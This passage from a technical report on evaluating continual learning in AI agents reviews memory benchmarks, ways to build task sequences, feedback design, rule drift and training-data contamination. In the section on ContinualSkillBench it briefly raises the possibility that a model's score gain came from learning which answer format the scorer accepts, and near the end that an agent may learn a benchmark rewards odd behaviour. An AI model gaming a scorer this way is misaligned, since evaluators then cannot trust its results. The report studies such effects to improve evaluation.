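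StreamBench can show how fast a system learns and, by comparison with an agent without memory, whether bad notes hurt its performance. But the rules never change, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that resists revising what it has learned. Each stream also has only one type of task, so it can test transfer only to close variants of that task. And because the evaluator reveals the right answer every time, the system doesn't have to investigate anything.

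A benchmark can also test broader transfer by varying the memory a system starts with. Zeng and colleagues ran the same ScienceWorld sequence twice, once with an empty memory and once with memory from simulated household tasks. The earlier experience raised Hippocam's score by 19.2 points and lowered Mem0's by 28.1.

LifelongAgentBench (2025) extends the approach to longer tasks. It has 500 tasks in databases, 500 in a Linux operating system and 396 in a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts). The agent does them one at a time in a fixed order. After each task, the evaluator deletes the database tables or destroys the simulated computer, so earlier work can help only through what the agent retains.

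Zheng and colleagues labelled every task with the skills it requires, such as sorting by two columns or changing a file's owner. To measure how closely two tasks are related, they calculated the share of each task's skills that the other also requires, then took the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one task needs four skills, another needs six, and three are common to both, the shares are 3/4 and 3/6 and the relatedness is 0.6. An evaluator can then check whether learning one task helps more with related tasks than with unrelated ones.

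In the main experiment, the harness put the agent's most recent successful attempts into its context. The table shows the success rate, with a dash where the computer ran out of memory.

| Model and environment | No past successes | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, databases | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
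| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge graph | 28% | 35% | 33% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B, databases | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, databases | 82% | 77% | 71% | 72% | – |

The smallest model gained 59 points on databases, while Qwen2.5-32B lost up to 11. But Qwen2.5-32B with no experience still beat the smallest model with 64 past successes. The tasks use SQL, the standard database language, and a model that already knows it well has little left to learn. Some of the smallest model's improvement may also be unrelated to SQL. Zheng and colleagues list breaking the required output format and never submitting an answer among the common failures, and a single successful example shows how to avoid both. The results also vary more than the table suggests. In another comparison in the same paper, the smallest model with 16 past successes scored 61% on databases, compared with 75% in the table.

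In this experiment, the harness chose what to keep, so an agent with good judgement about what to write down would have had no advantage. The harness also discarded failed attempts, the kind of experience that taught the refund agent about the manager's code. And since the rules of SQL don't change halfway through, the benchmark can't measure whether an agent revises what it has learned.

### MemoryArena

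MemoryArena (He et al., February 2026) tests whether agents can act on what they remember. It has 701 tasks, with an average of 6.9 subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session, and later ones depend on earlier results that the instructions don't repeat. The agent's memory is empty when a task begins. At the start of each session the agent retrieves what it needs from memory, and at the end it stores a record of what it did.

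The tasks come from four domains:

- In bundled shopping (150 tasks), the agent buys six products in turn, each compatible with earlier purchases. At every step it chooses among five options, two of them incompatible, and a preference such as the lowest price determines which of the other three is right.
- In group travel (270 tasks), travellers join a trip one after another. Some want to share an activity with an earlier traveller, while others want something defined by comparison, such as a hotel with a higher rating than Rebecca's.
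- In progressive web search (221 tasks), each session adds a condition, and the final answer must satisfy all of them. The researchers removed questions that an agent could answer in a single interaction.
- In formal reasoning (40 mathematics and 20 physics tasks), the agent works through the chain of intermediate results behind a claim in a real research paper.

The researchers compared thirteen systems. Four were models that kept the whole history in the context window. The other nine used GPT-5-mini with an external memory or a search tool over its past sessions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system completed.

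| System | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole history in context* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 30 | 9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| *External memory* | | | | | | |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
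| Mem0-g | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 12 |
| Mirix | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 35 | 13 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 35 | 12 |
| *Search over past sessions* | | | | | | |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Search by meaning | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| MemoRAG | 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 40 | 17 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |

The average gives each column equal weight, although physics has 20 tasks and travel has 270. If the average were weighted by the number of tasks, keyword search would come first at about 11%, followed by search by meaning at about 10%.

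No system completed a group trip, partly because one mistake fails the whole task. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 made 79% of its purchases correctly but completed only 12% of its bundles. If each of the six purchases in a bundle had an independent 79% chance of being right, it would have completed about 24% of them (0.79⁶). The number of purchases per bundle therefore explains much of the low score but not all of it. The rest of the shortfall is consistent with another of He and colleagues' findings, that success declined in later sessions for every method.

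External memory helped in some domains but not in others. In web search, where the record of a task can exceed 120,000 tokens, models using the five external memories completed 15% of tasks on average, compared with 4% for models given the whole history. In shopping, models using memory or search tools completed no tasks.

In individual cases, agents failed both when memory retrieval missed a detail and when they had the whole history. In one, the agent had bought a compact soundbar and needed a wall mount for a television. The rules said that compact models needed an articulating mount. Keyword search retrieved the rules but not the word "compact", and the agent bought the wrong mount. In another, a traveller wanted a breakfast within 10% of the price of Rebecca's $48 lunch. Letta gave the agent a 2,979-character summary that included the price, and the agent found a suitable restaurant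 for $45. The agent given the whole history, which ran to 20,042 characters, picked one for $19.

He and colleagues present these results as evidence that agents with nearly perfect scores on tests like LoCoMo do badly when they have to act. The low scores are clear, but the comparison is weak because some memory systems score far from perfectly on LoCoMo too. Bao and colleagues measured Mem0 at 64% to 67%, and in Zeng and colleagues' comparison Letta reached 52% and ReasoningBank 18%. Simple search supports the claim best. RAW-RAG scored 93.70% on LoCoMo, and MemoryArena's search by meaning works in a similar way, though without the second model that picks the best passages. That search had the highest average on MemoryArena, at 20%, and completed no shopping or travel task.

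It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to memory. He and colleagues gave an agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to do the work, which is close to giving it a perfect memory. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics. The agent still failed most tasks, so memory wasn't the only problem. In one shopping case, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it saw for $19.99 and missed a better match for $13.45. A better memory wouldn't have helped, because the model could already see all the options. A low MemoryArena score can therefore come from poor planning or careless comparison as easily as from poor memory.

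MemoryArena also doesn't measure whether an agent improves at a kind of work. The memory is empty at the start of every task, so an agent can't use anything from its first shopping bundle in its second. An agent that would improve over the 150 bundles if it kept its notes would get the same score as one that wouldn't improve.

### What recall tests are good for

A recall test can find a storage failure more directly than a task such as planning a group trip. When the trip goes wrong, somebody has to read through the record to find out whether the agent lost a preference, failed to look it up or planned badly. When a system gets a LoCoMo question wrong, the evaluator already knows which passages contain the answer and can check each stage. On MemoryAgentBench, Bao and colleagues measured how much of the necessary evidence each system retrieved and how well the answering model used the evidence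 it received. A system called MemU scored 19% on the first measure and 89% on the second, so its memory was clearly the weak point. The human audit in *LazyMem* also sorts errors by stage into retrieving the wrong material, editing it badly and answering wrongly.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that LoCoMo and LongMemEval could better separate memory from reasoning. Some of their questions require inference, such as whether a speaker is "middle-class or wealthy", and so favor systems that reason well. The paper proposes questions that need almost no reasoning, which would show whether a system lost a fact when extracting it, writing it or reading it back.

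Recall tests are also quick to run. On 110 questions about changing facts, RAW-RAG took about five minutes to store and search the histories, although EverMemOS took more than two and a half hours. MemoryArena has 4,850 subtasks, and GPT-5-mini took an average of 74 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours if they run one after another. MemoryArena reports that the expense made it impractical to test many models as the agent. Specialists with doctorates also spent eight to ten hours writing each of its formal reasoning tasks.

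Recall tests are easier to reproduce in one important respect, because every system reads the same text. In MemoryArena, an agent's own actions produce its history, so two memory systems never store exactly the same material. But the disputes over LoCoMo show that evaluators also need to use the same judge, prompts and scoring code.

It makes sense to run a recall test alongside a test of whether the system acts on what it has learned. If a system fails both, the evaluator should look at storage and retrieval first. If it recalls the facts and still acts badly, the fault probably lies in how it uses them.

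### Which abilities each test covers

The table shows whether each ability can raise or lower a test's main score. "Within a task" means the ability affects the score only until the next reset.

| Ability | GAIA, SWE-bench | LoCoMo, LongMemEval | StreamBench | LifelongAgentBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of acquisition | Within a task | No | Yes | Yes | Within a task |
| Retention | No | Facts only | Yes, but not separately | Recent successes only | Within a task |
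| Transfer | No | No | Near variants | Tasks with shared skills | Within a task |
| Revision | No | Dated facts, in LongMemEval | No | No | No |
| Resistance to interference | No | No | Yes, but not separately | Yes, but not separately | Within a task |
| Skill with unfamiliar tools | Within a task | No | Choice of tool only | No | No |
| Resuming unfinished work | No | No | No | No | Only between completed subtasks |
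| Resource use per unit of improvement | No | No | No | No | No |

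## Building a task sequence in which experience can help

If no existing test covers the abilities the evaluator cares about, she has to build her own task sequence, an ordered series of tasks in which earlier work may help with later work. The easiest way is to put an existing benchmark's tasks in a fixed order and let the system keep its notes between tasks, but this usually gives the system very little to learn.

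### Why chaining existing tasks fails

People who write ordinary benchmarks want each task to reveal something new about the system, so they pick tasks that have little in common. Suppose that in a sequence of 100 such tasks, a lesson from an earlier task could turn failure into success on only ten. A memory design that applies half of those lessons raises the score by five points, and one that applies a fifth raises it by two. But if the system passes about half of the tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by about five points. The evaluator couldn't tell the two designs apart, or tell either of them from having no memory.

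*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) adds the objection that chained tasks mostly test what a model learned in training, so a stronger model can do well on them without learning anything during the run. It argues that designers have to build each task sequence from the ground up, and it presents a benchmark of six sequences.

One of their own sequences is a partial exception. It uses 19 bug reports from SWE-bench, nine from the open-source project tablib and ten from another, tenacity. The researchers kept only substantial reports, with at least 600 characters of description and a fix that changed between 8 and 300 lines. They then took a run of consecutive reports from each project, spanning at most a year with no gap longer than 120 days. Reports this close together often concern the same files and use the same test commands, so an agent that remembers both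 can save steps.

Existing tasks can therefore work if they share a setting. But the overlap here was modest, and four of the twelve systems tested did worse with experience than without it. All twelve did better with experience on a database sequence the researchers designed for the purpose.

The scoring rule also affects whether learning is visible. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes SWE-Bench-CL as arranging software issues into sequences by repository. The benchmark records whether each fix works. Asawa and colleagues consider that measure saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for it to show improvement, so they also reward speed. A working fix scores 1 if submitted at the first of 40 allowed steps and 0.5 if submitted at step 21, while a failed fix scores 0.

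### Three conditions for a sequence

Asawa and colleagues accept a sequence only if it meets three conditions:

- Headroom: every system should start well below the highest possible score, because it lacks knowledge specific to these tasks.
- Shared hidden structure: the tasks must have regularities in common that the system isn't told and has to discover, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits.
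- A way to learn: earlier tasks must produce evidence that helps with later ones, such as error messages, failed tests or intermediate predictions.

The refund agent's shop meets all three. The agent needs six attempts at its first large refund, the £200 rule applies to every later one, and the form returns an error when the code is missing. But small changes to the shop would make experience of little or no use. If the error message stated the rule, the memory-wiped control would succeed on its second attempt every time, leaving little headroom. If every customer's refund followed a different rule, no lesson would carry over. And if the form accepted every refund and the accounts department cancelled the bad ones a week later without telling the agent, the agent would never learn of its mistakes.

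After two of the researchers check a proposed sequence, two or three experts in the field review it. They judge whether the work is realistic, whether knowledge from early steps would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. A round of review took each expert an average of 2.14 hours (range 1 to 4.5).

Experts can confirm that a task sequence contains something to learn, but they can't tell whether any current system will learn it. In the benchmark's medical sequence, the agent reads data from five studies of a fictional disease and predicts survival for 36 groups of patients. Each study covers only some of the groups, so the agent has to combine evidence from several. The experts agreed that this was possible, but none of the tested systems managed it. The highest scorer, GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context, did slightly worse than its control. An evaluator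 can't tell from such a result alone whether the systems are poor learners or the sequence is too hard to learn from.

*Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026) offers a way to test whether a task sequence contains something worth learning. An agent solves 20 related systems of equations in a row, with up to ten minutes for each and up to three minutes to update its notes. It does this once without memory, once with notes that start empty, and once with a "planted memory" that already contains the mathematical structure the systems share. If the planted notes help a lot, the sequence contains something worth learning, and the difference in performance between planted and self-written notes shows how much the agent failed to discover. If they don't help, either the shared structure has little value or the agent can't apply it.

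The experiment produced examples of both problems. Self-written notes reduced the total cost, but the savings soon levelled off. The agent increasingly wrote notes instructing itself to repeat a method that worked, although a faster one existed. The agent with planted notes used the full shortcut in one sequence but only part of it in the other, even though the notes had contained the necessary structure from the start.

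### The database sequence

The benchmark's database sequence puts these conditions into practice. The agent answers 40 questions about a ten-table database of Amazon products and their reviews. The database contains 50,000 products from each of three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 queries to explore the database before answering each question.

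The researchers altered the data so that its organisation would be realistic but hard to guess:

- They abbreviated the column names, so that "price" became "prc" and the column for verified purchases became "vrf".
- They stored prices as whole cents for electronics and as dollars for the other two groups.
- They left out the table of product attributes for electronics and the table of categories for musical instruments.
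- They added misleading columns, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

For each question, the agent receives

reward = 1 − (queries used ÷ 15)

if its answer is right, and 0 if the answer is wrong or it exceeds the budget. One question asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that already knows the right table and column can find out with one query, for a reward of 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent that has forgotten them needs two or three queries to rediscover them, which costs it between 0.13 and 0.20.

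Under this formula, saving three queries adds 0.2, while replacing a wrong answer with a right one that took three queries adds 0.8. A system can therefore gain a lot by making fewer mistakes, without becoming much faster. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, scoring 22.1 points out of 40 with experience and 8.2 in the control. A system that answered every question correctly after three queries would score 32, so the control must have answered many questions wrongly or used most of its budget on them. The gain measures learning either way, but it can't be interpreted simply as queries saved.

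The stated maximum of 40 is also slightly too high. The agent could reach it only by answering every question without running a query, and counting purchases in a database takes at least one. With one query per question, the total would be 40 × 14/15, or about 37.3.

After question 20, the researchers change the database, and the agent has to notice.

| Change | Effect on an agent that relies on its old notes |
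|---|---|
| Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, and the old column stays | Its queries still run but return outdated prices |
| Reviews of office products get a new column for verified status, with 30% of rows empty | It may overlook the new column, but an agent that relies only on that column misses 30% of reviews |
| Review dates for musical instruments move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear | Its queries still run but miss some reviews |
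| The attributes table for musical instruments gets a new name and loses rows, and another table replaces it | Its queries no longer reach the same data |

The old price and date columns are good tests of whether an agent revises what it has learned, because using them produces a believable number and no error message. Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The experienced agent may use the old price column out of habit, while the control, which sees both price columns for the first time on every question, may well choose the newer one. The gain from experience could then be negative on these questions. But many of the agent's other lessons, such as which groups lack a table, remain true and continue to save queries, so an average over all 20 later questions could hide the damage.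 The evaluator should report results separately for the questions that the migration affects.

### How closely to relate the tasks

A designer can relate tasks so loosely that no lesson carries over, or so obviously that any system with a memory will benefit. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares memory designs on two kinds of task stream, using coding, research and language tasks. In the controlled streams, later tasks can reuse part of a solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task, while the naive streams don't guarantee that such reuse is possible.

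The naive streams barely distinguished the memory designs, while the controlled streams separated them more clearly by how readily each design took in new lessons. The earlier example shows why. Its two designs differed by three points when ten of the 100 tasks offered a useful lesson, but they would differ by 24 points if 80 did, far more than chance would usually produce.

Naive streams are still worth including. Shu and colleagues found that they often yield small gains and can reveal cases where memory makes a system worse. When earlier tasks contain nothing relevant, any note the system retrieves is at best a distraction. A benchmark made up only of closely related tasks would favour a system that applies its latest lesson to everything, and would exaggerate how much memory helps in jobs where tasks rarely overlap.

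In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find related tasks among about 30,000 existing ones in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. A language model labelled the skills each task requires and judged whether doing one task would help with another. An algorithm then arranged 100 tasks in each domain from easy to hard, giving priority to tasks that might help with many later ones. Two people reviewed all 500 tasks and checked 400 of the model's judgements about pairs of tasks, agreeing with 89% of them.

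The researchers also measured how related the tasks in each sequence were, and other designers would do well to do the same. On average, the five preceding tasks covered 25.7% of the core skills that a task required, compared with 20.4% in a random order. The ordering therefore added only about five percentage points, and roughly three quarters of the required skills had not come up in the last five tasks. These figures depend on what counts as the same skill. The researchers used two methods to match skills, and only 18% of the matches found by either method were found by both.

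In August 2026, Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, both with state kept between tasks and with state reset before each one. Keeping the state from earlier tasks raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, and helped in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain.

It is less clear what the agents learned. In a further comparison covering two of the models and three domains, agents that wrote and revised a library of skills averaged 0.582, agents that kept only their history and the evaluator's feedback averaged 0.585, and the control averaged 0.469. Some of the largest improvements came on questions that give credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. On those questions in healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%. It may have learned some medicine from the feedback, but it may also have learned which answer format the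 scorer accepts. A designer can reduce this ambiguity by stating the format in every task, so that the control also has it.

Written skills tended to help when the output had to be exact, while history and feedback alone did better on most open-ended tasks. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), learned skills similarly helped on tasks with clear, reusable workflows and sometimes hurt on open-ended ones. A sequence of only routine procedures would therefore make written skills look more useful than they are in general.

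*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) is close to the other extreme. Before each advanced task, the agent practises two related basic tasks. A basic task combines two simple actions and an advanced one combines four. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can combine lessons, but the agent doesn't have to find the relevant experience among hundreds of records, because the evaluator has just supplied it.

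Planted notes can help a designer detect both mistakes. If the simplest memory system does as well as one with planted notes, the lessons are probably too obvious to distinguish good learners from poor ones. If a system with planted notes barely outperforms the control, the tasks may be too weakly related.

The order of related tasks is a separate choice. In the bug-fixing sequence, the agent finishes all the tablib reports before it starts on tenacity, so it can do well by relying on its most recent experience, except at the switch. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* instead supports streams that mix different kinds of work, with blurred boundaries between them. The agent then has to recognise which old lesson fits the current task, as it would in most jobs. But each kind of task comes up at irregular intervals, so it is harder to see how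 quickly the agent improves at any one kind.

### Making later work depend on earlier work

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, instead arranges the five levels of each task as a ladder, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 ladders, which cover 89 jobs in twelve fields. In one, a team uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, checks the design's security and writes notices for customers. The list of fixes from the first level is useful in several later levels.

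Each level has about 27 checklist items on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them to pass. An AI evaluator marks the items, and it agreed with human graders on 96.86% of items in a sample. Agreement on whole levels would be a more useful figure, because a single item wrongly marked as failed can keep the agent from reaching later levels.

The CLE Team ran each of the 17 systems through the benchmark twice. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could revise its work once. The table gives the percentage of the 600 levels that each system passed, and the percentage of ladders it completed when it could revise.

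| Harness and model | One submission | With feedback and revision | Whole ladders, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Code* | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.17 | 47.67 | 23.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.00 | 40.17 | 19.17 |
| *Codex* | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.83 | 33.17 | 17.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.83 | 33.17 | 12.50 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 20.33 | 25.33 | 8.33 |
| *Hermes-Agent* | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33 | 33.67 | 15.83 |
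| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.33 | 30.00 | 12.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.67 | 26.67 | 2.50 |
| Hy3 | 20.33 | 27.33 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.83 | 27.33 | 13.33 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22.50 | 24.00 | 5.00 |
| *OpenClaw* | | | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.67 | 24.00 | 5.83 |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 14.50 | 21.17 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.17 | 19.83 | 1.67 |
| Hy3 | 9.83 | 14.00 | 5.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.33 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
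| GLM 5.3 | 6.17 | 11.50 | 2.50 |

Feedback and revision raised the completion rate of 16 of the 17 systems, and the median rise across all 17 was 5.33 percentage points. With revision, the six models that ran in both the Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw harnesses passed a larger share of levels in Hermes-Agent, by an average of 11.42 percentage points.

The rise isn't good evidence of continual learning, because correcting a piece of work differs from doing the next piece better. With one submission per level, an agent that remembers nothing and has an even chance of passing on any submission would pass an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 levels per ladder, or 19%. With two, its chance of passing a level would be 75%, and it would pass an average of about 2.29 levels per ladder, or 46%. Its completion rate would rise by 26 points without any learning.

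Real agents improved much less than this, presumably because their second submission often fails for the same reason as the first. A better sign of learning would be an agent that needed its second submission less often as the run went on.

The CLE Team acknowledge that the two runs measure the combined effect of feedback and the extra attempt. They write that a matched run, with the harness reset before each task, would show what retained knowledge contributes, but they don't report one among their main results. Experience could therefore account for much of the best score of 47.67%, or none of it. A matched run would also measure only what carries over from one ladder to the next. To measure learning within a ladder, the evaluator would have to erase the agent's state before each level but keep its earlier files, since later levels may need them.

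The rule that a failed level forfeits the later ones causes another problem. Readers can work out from the published pass rates how many levels Claude Code with Opus 5 attempted when it could revise its work.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
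| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The agent attempted only 92 of the 314 levels that count as failures. It never saw the other 222, so its score doesn't measure how it would have done on them. The pass rates in the last column can't show learning either, because the agent reached the fourth level on only 47 ladders, and those probably suited it best from the start.

Results from weaker systems provide even less evidence of how they use experience. With one submission per level, GLM 5.3 in OpenClaw attempted 157 of the 600 levels, and only five of those were beyond the second level.

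An evaluator could remedy this with the benchmark's existing software, which can start a ladder at any level, with prepared files standing in for the earlier work. She could run each level separately and, after a failure, let the agent move on using files that a competent colleague would have left. Every system would then attempt all 600 levels, and she could repeat the run with the state erased as a control. But this would be expensive. Claude Code with Opus 5 cost $721 for the 378 levels it attempted with revision. At the same cost per level, all 600 would cost about $1,140, and the control would roughly double that.

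### How much feedback to give

The feedback after each task also affects which ability the sequence measures. Suppose the evaluator tells the refund agent, "Large refunds need a manager's code." The agent only has to store that sentence and use it later, so the sequence tests only memory. If the evaluator instead says, "That refund failed," the agent has to investigate why before it has a rule to store, so the sequence also tests whether it can find things out for itself.

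Existing benchmarks cover most of this range. In Zeng and colleagues' runs of StreamBench, the system saw the reference answer after every task. *MetaClaw* (2026), which simulates a series of workdays, includes each question's result in the next question as corrective feedback. *Continual Learning Exam* gives the category of the mistake but not the individual checklist items. The medical sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* gives no scores between tasks, so the agent can learn only by comparing the studies.

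Very limited feedback can mislead an agent. In the benchmark's sales sequence, the agent forecasts demand for 75 combinations of product, shop and year. It receives one score for the whole forecast, along with the past year's sales from a single shop. In one run, after a score of 0.945, the agent decided that its New York forecasts for items such as a king-size bed had been too high. It predicted flat sales of about 230 beds a year, and its next score was 0.936. It then decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 beds to 580 over five years. Asawa and colleagues treat this as a failure to retain what the agent had already learned about long-run demand. That is fair, but the agent also could not tell from a single score which of its 75 forecasts had been wrong.

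A sensible default is to give the system the feedback that a person doing the same job would get. The benchmark's experts check this when they judge how realistic the tasks are. To find out why a system fails, an evaluator can run the sequence again with fuller feedback. A system that improves only with the fuller feedback probably has more trouble working out lessons than storing them.

### When lessons should stop being true

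A task sequence without drift favours agents that never revise what they have learned. But a sequence can also appear to drift when nothing has changed, and an agent should then keep what it has learned.

In the radio sequence of *Continual Learning Bench*, the agent uses 90 scans to map which parts of a frequency band transmitters use. Early scans mainly show five wide channels, four narrow ones begin to appear from scan 31, and the full set of 13 becomes active from scan 61. Transmitters can also fall silent for long periods, but the underlying set of channels never changes, and an agent that deletes a silent one from its map loses points. In the database sequence, by contrast, an agent loses points by trusting facts that are no longer true. Including both kinds of sequence prevents a system from winning by always keeping old lessons or always dropping them.

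A designer can also make an old lesson useful again. In the benchmark's poker sequence, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits. One who calls every bet plays hands 1 to 20 and returns for hands 51 to 60. Another, who bets aggressively, plays hands 21 to 50 and returns for the last 25. If the agent kept its notes on an opponent who left and marked them as inactive, it can use them as soon as the opponent returns, whereas an agent that deleted them has to work out the same habits again.

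Designers can also use real changes instead of inventing them. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which automatically builds tests from news events, changes to open-source programming interfaces and people's changing preferences. These changes are realistic, and designers can refresh the tests with new ones. But designers have less control over when a real change happens, and are less sure which lessons it makes false, than when they invent a migration. A newer model may also know about the change from its training.

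The more often a rule changes, the less experience can help. Even an agent that notices every change immediately has to discover the new rule each time, while the control has to rediscover the current rule on every job. If the rule changes every two jobs, the agent can avoid at most half of the control's discoveries. If it changes every twenty, the agent can avoid up to 95%. Frequent changes therefore provide more evidence about how well a system revises what it has learned, but they reduce how much any system can benefit from learning.

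## Keeping prior knowledge from passing as learning

Even in a well-built task sequence, the source of an improvement can be unclear. Suppose the refund agent's shop runs a popular software package, and somebody once explained the manager's code on a support forum. The agent fails its first large refund, reads the error message and gets the next one right. It may have worked out the rule from its failure, or the message may have triggered recall of a forum post in its training data, and the scores would be the same in both cases.

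The memory-wiped control removes part of this problem because it runs on the same model and so has the same knowledge from training. If the model knows the rule from the start, both versions succeed immediately and the gain is zero. But the control doesn't correct for training knowledge that the agent recalls only after experience prompts it. Suppose the agent's first session reveals only which package the shop uses, and the model then recalls twenty of the package's quirks. Its notes give it a large gain, although it learned only one fact from experience and the rest from training. That gain is useful to the shop, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with software that nobody has written about.

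### Checking what a model already knows

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect the test files along with the rest of the web, or collect blog posts and worked solutions that preserve a problem's structure. They may also train on practice questions that resemble the test, or include the test on purpose to raise a score. The effect can be measurable even on simple problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a comparison in which some models' accuracy was up to 8% higher on GSM8k, a public set of mathematics problems, than on GSM1k, a clean counterpart.

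Most leading developers don't publish their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, so evaluators can rarely check for contamination directly and have to infer it from a model's behaviour. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing method of doing this is consistently reliable. Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, because they may have trained on chains of reasoning about the test questions, while detectors usually have only the questions and answers, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

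A simpler check is to quiz the model. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, asked two models about specific situations in the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge. GPT-4o showed contamination or hallucination on three of ten questions, but it played worse than Claude, and in one case it had the right information but failed to act on it. Ten questions are too few to rule out prior knowledge, and a question may not elicit knowledge that playing the game would.

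*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) uses a stricter check to select training questions. A model answers each question twice, once with the source document and once from memory. The question is kept only if the first answer meets at least 60% of the marking criteria, the second meets at most 30%, and the difference is at least 40 points. 32.5% of the questions failed this check. The designer of a task sequence could do the same with planted notes in place of the document, and drop any task that the model can do nearly as well without the notes.

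### Five remedies and their costs

Checking what a model already knows is unreliable, so designers try to build tasks that it can't already know. The easiest source is obscure material that already exists, such as the little-known card game Earthborne Rangers or the esoteric programming languages in EsoLang-Bench. The people who made this material had their own reasons to make it coherent, so it can be as rich as any other real material. But the designer can't verify that it is obscure to the model. A single fan's guide in the training data may be enough to make it familiar, and each new model may have been trained on more text than the last.

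Newly written material is safer but takes much more work to produce. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts prepared 500 documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. (CL-bench is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench, which includes the database sequence.) The experts invented some content, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered other content, and took the rest from niche or very recent sources. Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours, or some 10,000 hours in total. The effort seems to have worked. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the documents, and *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that the same model solved less than 1% without them. Recall can therefore explain at most about one in 24 of its successes. However, a solution had to meet all of a task's criteria, 16.6 on average,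 so a model could have known quite a lot about a document's subject and still scored zero.

Even unpublished problems may enter training data after a benchmark is released, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. A new task can also resemble material the model has already seen. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) separates exact copies of test items from domain-level contamination, where the training data contains items of the same kind. Even if the designer has only just invented the £200 limit, the model may already have learned from its training data that large payments need approval.

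Designers can make new versions with little extra work by hiding parameters that change from run to run. If the refund software picks its limit at random from £50, £100 and so on up to £400, a memorised answer is useless. But a model that has seen earlier versions still knows that there is a limit, and can find it in three tests by halving the range each time. A model that hasn't seen them must first discover that the amount matters at all. Random parameters therefore don't remove the advantage of already knowing the rule's form.

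A stronger method is to use rules that contradict common sense, which make prior knowledge misleading. In an example from *Learning to Learn from Context*, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but scored almost zero after the researchers rewrote the standard with different names and numbers. However, the score then combines two abilities, discovering a rule and giving up a wrong expectation. An agent may also notice that the benchmark rewards strange behaviour and start with the least sensible option, which would be a poor habit in real work.

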